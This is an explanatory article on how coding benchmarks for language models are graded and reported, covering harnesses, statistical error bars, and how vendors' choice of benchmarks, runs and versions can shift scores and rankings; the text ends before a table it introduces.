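# Benchmark selection and the fair evaluation of coding models

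## What a coding benchmark score measures and who reports it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run each new model on several benchmarks. When they announce the model, they usually publish a launch table comparing its percentage score on each benchmark with those of a few rivals. Buyers and programmers use these tables to work out which model writes the best code. Outside testers also run the same models and often rank them differently.

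A percentage in a launch table can be accurate and still mislead readers, because someone chose the benchmark, the software around the model and which run to report. Those choices are easiest to see by following a single task from start to finish.

### From a bug report to a percentage

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started the best-known family of coding benchmarks. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They selected the ones that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

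One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes the report and its test. A coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code, receives the text of the report and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. A sensible agent will search for `kernS`, reproduce the crash, read the function and change a few lines. It then submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

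A program grades the patch by applying it and running two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it. In this task, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the repair, so they catch patches that fix one function but break another. The agent solves the task only if both groups pass. Nobody reads the code, so how well it is written does not affect the grade.

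The kernS bug is fairly simple. In the original SWE-bench, the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average human solution edits 33 of them, which means much of the work is finding the lines to change.

The score is the share of tasks that the agent solves, so an agent that solves 400 out of 500 scores 80%. When each task gets a single attempt, this figure is usually called pass@1. Because agents vary from run to run, testers often run each task several times and average the results, so a task solved in two attempts out of three counts for two thirds. The average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran every task three times. Its two best agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, averaged 43.5% and 41.9%, but each solved only 29.2% of the tasks in all three attempts.

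Some tasks cannot be graded by running a test. Part of SWE Atlas consists of questions about a codebase, and a second language model grades each answer against a checklist of about ten items, all of which must pass. In one task, the agent had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. The GPT-5.4 agent started a real database, created two contacts that shared an address, sent four test replies through the system and reproduced the fault. It failed the task because it never tried a reply that matched no contact, which was on the checklist. If a model scores 40% on questions like these, the other 60% of its answers may still be useful.

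### Seven benchmarks

The benchmarks below cover the main kinds of coding task, from short puzzles to changes that run across a large project.

- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected in 2024, after hired developers had screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests.
- SWE-Bench Pro is a harder relative from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average human solution changes 107 lines across four files.
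- Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, well beyond ordinary programming. The sample task on Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page is to fit two peaks in a laser measurement of graphene and write the numbers to a file.
- DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote them from scratch, as Epoch AI notes, and never added the solutions to the projects themselves, which makes it less likely that a model saw them in training.
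- FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out to grade whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and they keep the tasks unpublished.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA is the question-answering part of SWE Atlas, with 124 questions like the one about misdirected email.
- LiveCodeBench uses short puzzles from programming contests. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, recorded the date of each contest, so that testers can use only puzzles newer than a model's training data.

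A score of 60% on one coding benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another, and even the unit can differ. For its headline score, FrontierCode gives zero to a patch that fails any essential requirement and partial or full credit to other patches, depending on their quality. The score is therefore an average mark rather than the share of tasks solved.

The same benchmark name can also refer to different tests. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 others and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Under the team's numbering rule, testers have to rerun their agents when the first digit changes. A Terminal-Bench score without a version number is therefore of little use for comparison.

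### Why a model has no score of its own

A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file or run a test, it needs a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the software that supplies its instructions and tools, manages its memory, sets its time limits and controls when it may retry. OpenAI sells a harness called Codex, and Anthropic has Claude Code. The academic mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

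The harness can matter enormously. In 2024 OpenAI looked up the published results for its GPT-4 model on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. They ran from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one, a tenfold difference with the same model inside. Gaps among good harnesses are smaller now, but they can still change the order. Raghavendra and colleagues tested both leading models twice, once in the maker's own harness and once in mini-SWE-agent:

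| Model | Maker's own harness | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 38.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 comes first in one column and second in the other. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, so neither lead is firm. This suggests that the two models were about level, and that either company could truthfully have published a column that ranked its own model first.

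Scores also have to be reported with the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it computes before it answers. On one part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues measured 15.7% for GPT-5 at high effort and 14.9% at medium. That gap is small, but the two settings differ in cost and speed. An agentic score therefore describes an agent variant, meaning one model in one harness at one reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states this as a rule: "Each public row is an agent variant, not a model." LiveCodeBench is a partial exception because the model can write its program without an agent, though the prompt and effort setting still affect the score.

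No harness is neutral. The maker's own harness is closer to what a customer will use, while a shared minimal one makes it easier to compare the models themselves. The SWE-bench website has both a full leaderboard of arbitrary systems and a "Bash Only" list that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Even on the "Bash Only" list, results from the first and second major releases of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

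### Who publishes the scores

Scores reach the public by three routes. One is the launch table, which contains vendor-reported scores, published by the company that makes the model. The vendor knows its model best and can build a harness to suit it. In 2024, Anthropic described a harness it had optimised for an updated version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, consisting of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Using a tuned harness is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but it makes for a poor comparison when the rival's score comes from an untuned one.

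Benchmark developers also keep leaderboards, but they vary in how much they check the entries. SWE-bench marks the entries that its own team ran or directly checked, so an entry without the mark relies on the submitter's own report.

An independent index is a ranking of models by an organization that does not make them, usually based on an average over several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA itself and averages the scores in its Coding Agent Index. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes results for single benchmarks and runs some of them itself. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, its version of that benchmark includes only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines.

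In practice the routes overlap. Cognition wrote FrontierCode and, according to its *Research* page, also trains coding models, so it is both a benchmark author and a vendor. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench team thanks OpenAI, Anthropic and two other AI developers for grants that support its leaderboard runs. Knowing who had a stake in a test is useful, although a stake does not show that a score is wrong.

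Who ran the benchmark also matters. The results on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page come from Cognition's own leaderboard, so the same number on both sites is a single measurement.

### How precise a score is

Suppose that an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, just as a second opinion poll would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the measured score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the typical distance, or standard error, is

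SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.8 and n = 500 this gives √(0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the honest reading of "80%" is somewhere between about 76.5% and 83.5%.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Extra attempts at the same tasks help less than new tasks would, since a task that is hard on the first attempt is usually hard on the third. Miller warns against counting repeated answers as separate questions. SWE Atlas counts them that way, so its margins of 3.3 points are somewhat too narrow.

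The formula covers only sampling error. It does not account for a change of harness, which moved GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points on identical tasks.

### Three choices, and two ways to look stronger

Whoever publishes a score has already made three choices that can flatter a model.

A vendor first chooses which benchmarks to report. Some selection is unavoidable because there are too many benchmarks to print, and a vendor may drop one for a good reason, such as every leading model now scoring near the top. Selection becomes cherry-picking when it depends on how well the vendor's model did. A reader who sees only the finished table usually cannot tell whether the vendor cherry-picked.

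The publisher also chooses the harness, the reasoning effort, the time limit, whether the agent may use the internet, and which model version or run to show. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the effort with the best average. They disclose this rule and apply it to every model. Still, the highest of several noisy averages tends to be slightly too high, and a model with more effort settings has more chances of a lucky result. A customer who leaves the setting at its default may also never see the reported performance.

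Any of these choices can raise a model's score, its rank, or both. An easier benchmark can raise every model's score by 20 points without changing their order. Leaving a higher-scoring competitor out of the table improves a model's rank but not its score.

Deng and colleagues published results for two parts of SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public tasks and 276 tasks from startups' private code. On the public tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8%. On the private tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 9.1% and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. Each score has a standard error of around two points, so Sonnet 4's lead on the public tasks could easily be due to chance, while GPT-5's lead on the private tasks is harder to dismiss. Someone promoting Sonnet 4 would prefer to report the public tasks, where it has both its higher score and its higher rank, while someone promoting GPT-5 would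 have to choose between its higher score on the public tasks and its higher rank on the private ones.

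## How vendors choose the benchmarks they announce

Readers can learn very little from one launch table about how the vendor chose its benchmarks. Comparing many tables is more useful, and Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected a year's worth in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*.

### A year of announcements

The researchers picked 11 prominent developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and the Allen Institute for AI. They read the main announcements for 139 model releases from 2025 and recorded every benchmark by hand. They found no benchmarks for 27 releases and 231 different benchmarks across the other 112. Coding was one of many categories, along with others such as mathematics and image understanding.

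Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, a set of math contest problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of releases. If developers chose it independently, two random announcements would both include it only about 22% of the time. The fifteenth most common benchmark appeared in 16% of releases.

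These shares are percentages of benchmarks, so they do not describe a typical developer's table. If a developer reports nine common tests and one obscure one, the obscure test counts toward the 63.2%, even though most of the table is comparable with other developers' tables.

Only three of the 15 most popular benchmarks test coding: LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot. LiveCodeBench was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but ranked 14th for closed ones. SWE-bench Verified ranked fourth for closed models and seventh for open-weight ones. So in 2025, someone comparing a closed model with an open-weight one could easily have found no coding benchmark that both developers had reported.

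Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. Only 53.7% of the releases that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding benchmark. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it coding and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba used vague headings such as "text". The benchmark's contest puzzles do require reasoning, so the reasoning label is defensible. But a reader who sees a high score under "reasoning" and another under "coding" may count the same skill twice.

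Developers increasingly create their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found 36 that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, more than half of them dating from 2025. OpenAI featured ten of its own.

The study covers only announcements, so a score missing from a company's blog post may well be in the model card, the longer technical document that often comes with a release. It also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether selection is getting worse. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the assignments, but nobody measured how often independent readers would have agreed. This matters for claims about which skills developers emphasise but hardly affects the 63.2% and 38.5% figures, which depend only on matching names. The paper also dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025 instead of 2024.

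Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices". Their data firmly support the narrower claim that the benchmark tables are hard to compare. Proving cherry-picking would require the scores that companies measured but chose not to publish, which outsiders don't have.

### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot run

A reader who distrusts a Terminal-Bench score can look for another tester's result. Some vendors also publish scores on private tasks, for which no other tester's results are available.

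In April 2026, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which has a table near the top with two coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4%. The second benchmark, Expert-SWE (Internal), is a set of long tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 68.5%. The Expert-SWE cells for Anthropic and Google are blank, which the German news site heise online cited in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* as one reason the figures were hard to compare.

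SWE-Bench Pro is missing from that top table. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. OpenAI mentioned its own score in the text but printed Anthropic's only in the full results at the end of the page. *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, a review of the launch, relays a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had buried SWE-Bench Pro in favour of a "kind of random" internal test.

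Both scores are on the page, so this was not concealment, but the layout changed what a hurried reader saw, and the timing looks awkward. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI declared SWE-bench Verified unfit for judging the strongest models and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Two months later the company left the benchmark it had recommended out of its headline table. OpenAI did mark the SWE-Bench Pro row with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization, meaning that models may have learned some answers in training.

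Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week earlier. According to Ganhotra, that launch included an "internal autonomous agentic coding evaluation" in which Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has a private test called CursorBench. In May 2026, Cursor used version 3.1 to promote its own model, Composer 2.5. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, CursorBench also has scores for other companies' models. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, for example, an early customer places Opus 5 "just under" Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model, on CursorBench. People outside Cursor still can't check or rerun the tasks.

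The version number matters as much here as for a public test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2. On version 4.0, the same model scored 46.6% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 57.8%. A reader who overlooked the version numbers would think Anthropic's newer model was 12 points worse than the old one.

Both version 4.0 scores come from the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that all nine rows of the launch table compare Opus 5.5 only with Opus 5. The same month, OpenAI's coding table in *GPT-6 Astra* included a private database migration test that OpenAI also ran on two Anthropic models. The table below lists what a reader could compare in each case.

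| Private benchmark | Launch | Other models with a published score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-SWE (Internal) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 only |
| Anthropic's internal agentic coding evaluation | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Anthropic's previous model only |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Opus 5 only |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |

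A comparison with the vendor's own earlier model can be good evidence of improvement if the vendor ran both models the same way. A buyer can't use it to judge which company's model is better. Even when a vendor does test its rivals' models, as OpenAI did with the migration tasks, the vendor itself has written the tasks, run the tests and scored the results.

Leaving out rivals' scores doesn't always make a vendor's model look better. Other companies also report scores on two of the coding benchmarks listed for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic would apparently have won that comparison.

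Ganhotra proposes that private benchmarks meet the same standard as public ones, which he sums up as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A vendor would publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what it did to limit leaks. The vendor could do all this without revealing the tasks.

### Innocent reasons for a changed selection

Benchmarks eventually stop being informative, so vendors need to change which ones they report. But a vendor can give a good reason for dropping a test whether or not it was the real reason.

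Saturation is the easiest reason to check. Vals AI, an independent tester, stopped running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on new models because performance had saturated, according to its archived *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page. The top three models in its June 2026 ranking were GPT-5.5 (73.2%), Opus 4.8 (70.0%) and Opus 4.7 (68.5%). Those scores are close together, though far from 100%. Vals AI had no model of its own to protect, so its decision supports any vendor that dropped the same test. OpenAI's September table uses the replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which its six models range from 19.1% to 57.9%, so the newer version separates them again.

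A benchmark may also turn out to be faulty. OpenAI's September table omits SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI had already explained why. In July 2026 it published an audit that found about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Giving a reason in advance is much better evidence of good faith than giving one only after a bad result. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published its verdict on each task, which Ganhotra says it did not do.

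Companies do not apply this standard evenly. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the critique. OpenAI still included the exam in September 2026. That choice doesn't look self-serving, because GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, and OpenAI could have cited the critique as a reason to drop the exam.

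Vendors also design models for different uses. A company selling a coding agent has little reason to feature contest puzzles, and a table that compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade. Intended use is a plausible explanation for a vendor's choice of benchmarks when the selection stays the same from launch to launch or changes along with the product. It is a weak explanation when a vendor describes two successive models as its best for software engineering but judges them by different tests.

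Expert-SWE was one of two coding tests in OpenAI's headline table in April, but by September OpenAI no longer included it in its coding results. OpenAI may have dropped it because it found faults in the test, because newer models solved nearly all of it, or because GPT-6 Astra did badly on it. The tasks are private, so no independent tester can run GPT-6 Astra on them and rule out a poor score.

### A statistical test for strategic reporting

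*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that vendors select benchmarks based on their models' results and found no significant evidence of this.

Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one half a unit below it about 27%.

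The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. They chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, because otherwise the whole scale could shift or stretch without changing any prediction. GPT-5 at high effort had an estimated capability of 2.65, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

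To test for strategic reporting, the researchers estimated each model's capability twice. The first estimate used "optimized-for" benchmarks, defined as those on which at least one of eight large labs had ever published a score. The second used benchmarks that none of the eight had reported. If labs train for the benchmarks they report, or report only those on which their models do well, the first estimate should be higher.

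The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. That left nine in the reported group, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most data. They put the same anchor in both groups to make the scales match, and repeated the comparison with different anchors. On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks.

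A gap of that size could arise by chance, depending on which benchmarks fell into which group. To test this, the researchers split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap each time. The p-value for each anchor is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. These p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. All were above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not find evidence of gaming.

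It is not strong evidence of honesty either, because a test with only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. A difference of 0.12 units is only two to three months of progress, but the ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another. On the imaginary benchmark with a slope of 2, an extra 0.12 units would raise a score from 50% to 56%, which is enough to change which model comes first in many launch tables.

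A larger problem is that the test pools all the labs. If Anthropic reports a benchmark and Google leaves it out, the benchmark counts as "optimized-for" when the researchers assess Google's models too. The test can therefore detect a general tendency for models to do better on the benchmarks the industry favours, but if every lab gained the same 0.12 units, the ranking wouldn't change. The test is badly suited to detecting a single vendor that omits a benchmark on which a rival beats it, and that choice matters most to someone reading a launch table.

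The result is even less informative about coding. Going by the paper's lists, only three of the nine reported benchmarks (Aider Polyglot, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench) mainly test programming or command-line work. The others cover subjects such as mathematics, video and desktop computer use. The unreported benchmarks are just as mixed, and the candidates include story writing and computer games. Coding models could be gaining a lot from selection without the effect showing in such a broad average.

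Ho and colleagues found differences between vendors on coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. These differences also mean that Anthropic would gain from a benchmark table with mostly coding tests and Google from one with mostly image tests, even if each was only describing what its models do best.

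In the paper, a single capability number predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. So a vendor probably can't make a weak model look like a leader just by picking among well-known tests. Benchmark selection can most affect comparisons between models that are already close, which is where buyers usually need help. Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs the paper examined, paid for the research and employed two of the authors, though the code is public and anyone can repeat the test.

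### How to find what a table leaves out

A reader can find most omissions in an hour or so by comparing documents that are already public.

1. Copy the coding rows into a grid, with the version number of each benchmark and a mark in every blank cell. A blank may mean only that nobody ran the test, so treat it as a missing score rather than a loss. In OpenAI's September table, the row for the private migration tasks has no score for Opus 5, although Opus 5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra in another coding row.

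2. Compare the grid with the vendor's previous launches. OpenAI listed three coding benchmarks for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and none of them appeared in the same version in September. For GPT-6.2 in November the company cited FrontierCode 2.0, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, whereas in September it had used version 1.1. When a benchmark has changed, look for a column in which the vendor ran its older model on the new version, since that is the only fair measure of progress.

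3. Read the launches of the main rivals from the same few weeks. They may report a benchmark that the vendor omitted, or a model that it left out. The software company Vellum noticed that Meta had reported 75.4% on DeepSWE for its Muse Spark 1.3 model in the same week that OpenAI published a table topped by GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%. OpenAI may simply have had no time to add it, and on 113 tasks a gap of 1.3 points is well within chance. Still, a reader of OpenAI's table alone would not know that a rival had claimed a higher score.

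4. Look up each benchmark on its own leaderboard and with an independent tester. This can supply missing models, and it also shows whether the vendor's lead holds up elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a lead of 13.3 points over Opus 4.7. Vals AI also ranked GPT-5.5 ahead, but by 4.7 points, after running both models in the same harness.

5. For every row or model that has gone missing, search for a reason and note its date. A public audit or an independent tester's decision from before the launch is reassuring. If there is no reason, find the missing score. An omission that would have lowered the vendor's rank deserves more suspicion than one that would have made no difference, and a run of such omissions over several launches deserves more than a single case.

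When nobody outside the company can supply a missing score, as with Expert-SWE, the row is best left out of any ranking and used only as the vendor's own evidence that its new model beats its old one.

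## How much selection can change a score or a ranking

Outsiders cannot see the scores a company left out, but they can work out how much difference leaving scores out could make. An invented case with three models and six benchmarks illustrates this.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 55 | 63.3 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 63.3 |
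| C | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63.3 |

Each row adds up to 380, so all three models average 380 / 6 ≈ 63.3. Now suppose that each company has room for three benchmarks in its launch table and picks the three on which its own model scored highest. (C's company has to break a tie for the third.) The averages become:

| Benchmarks reported | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
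| 1, 2 and 6 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 56.7 |
| 3, 4 and 6 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

Each company can now claim to have the leading model using only accurate numbers. The scores also rose, by 8.3 points for A, 5.0 for B and 6.7 for C.

There are 20 ways to choose three benchmarks out of six. Model A comes first in seven of them, model B in seven and model C in six. So if a company chose three benchmarks without looking at any scores, the model it announced as the winner would depend on chance.

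### When selection cannot change the winner

Choosing benchmarks can change the ranking only because the models have different strengths. The gap between two models' averages is the average of their gaps on each benchmark, so a model that leads on every benchmark also leads on average. If a fourth model, D, beat A on all six benchmarks, no selection from them could put A ahead, and A's company could avoid showing A below D only by leaving D out of the table.

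Benchmark selection can also rarely reverse a ranking when one model is better on almost every benchmark. Suppose D trails A by 5 points on benchmark 1 and leads by 10 on each of the others. A scores higher only in a table that contains benchmark 1 alone, because adding any second benchmark gives D an average lead of 2.5 points.

Leading coding models do trade places like this, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro.

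Oh (2026), in *Position*, used three tests to measure how easily such reversals happen on ten public leaderboards in fields such as language, images, audio and forecasting. One was the breakdown point, the smallest share of a leaderboard's parts whose deletion would reverse the order of two models. For D and A, it is five out of six. Oh treated a breakdown point of 20% or less as fragile. The other two tests were whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the parts, and whether its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps between the two models.

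In more than half of the comparisons among leading models, the model with the better average failed at least one test. Failing a single test is easy, so this doesn't mean that half of the leaders would lose their places. On a 57-subject knowledge benchmark that Oh examined more closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, and the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57.

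### How many models could be made to win

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tried the six-benchmark exercise on real scores, though not those of coding agents. They took the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and ranked the models again for every possible subset of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

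The other 49 models never came first with any four tasks, so selection has limits even when many models are compared. The six winners may not have come first equally often, and one model could have won most of the 70 rankings.

Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreement between rankings of 32 image models on 19 tasks. The ranking on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means that on average the two rankings put about 80% of model pairs in the same order and 20% in opposite orders. On some tasks, more pairs were in opposite orders than in the same order.

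A company that searches for a flattering subset can get a better result than a random choice would give. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for 13 methods of forecasting things like road traffic and tourist numbers. They ran every method on the same collection of datasets, then searched for the subsets on which each one ranked highest. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, six of the 13 methods (46%) could be presented as the best and ten (77%) as one of the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%.

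Using more datasets makes it harder to improve a method's ranking through selection but does not prevent it. With six datasets, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset and could still be presented as the best.

These percentages are the most a researcher could achieve by running every test and hiding most of the results. They do not estimate how often anyone does this. Seven of the 13 methods could not rank first on any set of four datasets. Methods with uneven results, such as TCN, had the most to gain. DeepAR did poorly almost everywhere, so there were few good results to select.

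A method can beat the standard one on some datasets and still be worthless overall. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a large public collection of time series, describes a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method performed poorly across the whole collection but beat the standard method on all 20 datasets selected for reporting.

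All three studies are analogies for coding, so their percentages may not carry over, although their arithmetic does. Coding benchmarks probably have more in common than road traffic and tourism do, and the more the benchmarks agree, the fewer models selection can put in first place. The finding by Ho and colleagues that one capability number predicts scores fairly well also suggests that benchmarks tend to agree.

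### The mix of tasks inside one benchmark

A single benchmark also involves selection, because its makers decide how many tasks of each kind to include. Suppose model X solves 80% of Python tasks and 50% of tasks in other languages, while model Y solves 70% and 65%. On a benchmark with 80% Python tasks, X scores 74% and Y scores 69%. If half of the tasks are in Python, X scores 65% and Y scores 67.5%. All tasks in the original SWE-bench came from Python projects, so it would rank X first.

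*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how much selection changes results on general questions. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks in which a language model has labelled each question by subject and by the skill it requires. The researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, with the subjects balanced, and in the proportions found in two popular evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated the procedure 100 times and compared the results of 15 open-weight models.

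Switching among the four mixes moved a model's score by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest shifts were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. Many models changed rank, but the broad order from strong to weak stayed the same.

Concentrating on one subject had a larger effect. Between the science questions and the art and sports questions, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) reversed their order. This is close to a worst case, because few people would choose a science assistant by testing it on sports. The three-to-five-point shifts are more relevant to launch tables, because all four mixes are reasonable ways to build a general test and none had to be picked to flatter a model.

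BenchHub's results do not cover coding agents either. Designers of a coding benchmark also choose proportions, such as the share of tasks in each programming language or the balance between bug fixes and new features. The X and Y example shows that these choices can matter, but BenchHub does not estimate how much they matter for real coding models.

### The best of several attempts

A company can also keep the benchmark fixed and choose among versions of a model or runs of the same version. The effect on coding scores can be calculated directly.

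Suppose a lab has ten candidate versions of a model, each of which would solve 80% of an unlimited supply of tasks. The lab tests all ten on 500 tasks, where each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and reports the highest score. If the ten errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the true 80%. The lab would typically report almost 83%.

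In practice the errors are not independent, because all ten versions attempt the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to be a little easy, every version gains, and the lab gets nothing extra by choosing among them. It can profit only from the part of the error that differs between versions. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is

gain = e_n × SE × √(1 − ρ)

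where SE is the standard error of one score and e_n is the average highest value among n independent draws from a standard bell curve. With ρ = 0 the gain is the full 2.8 points. With ρ = 1 all the versions get the same score and the gain is zero.

Suppose that a single version of an agent is run repeatedly on the 500 tasks. It always solves 350, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100, so its average score is 80%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks can change the result from run to run, and the number solved has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of 1.8 points is larger because it also includes the variation from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The table shows the expected gain from reporting only the best result.

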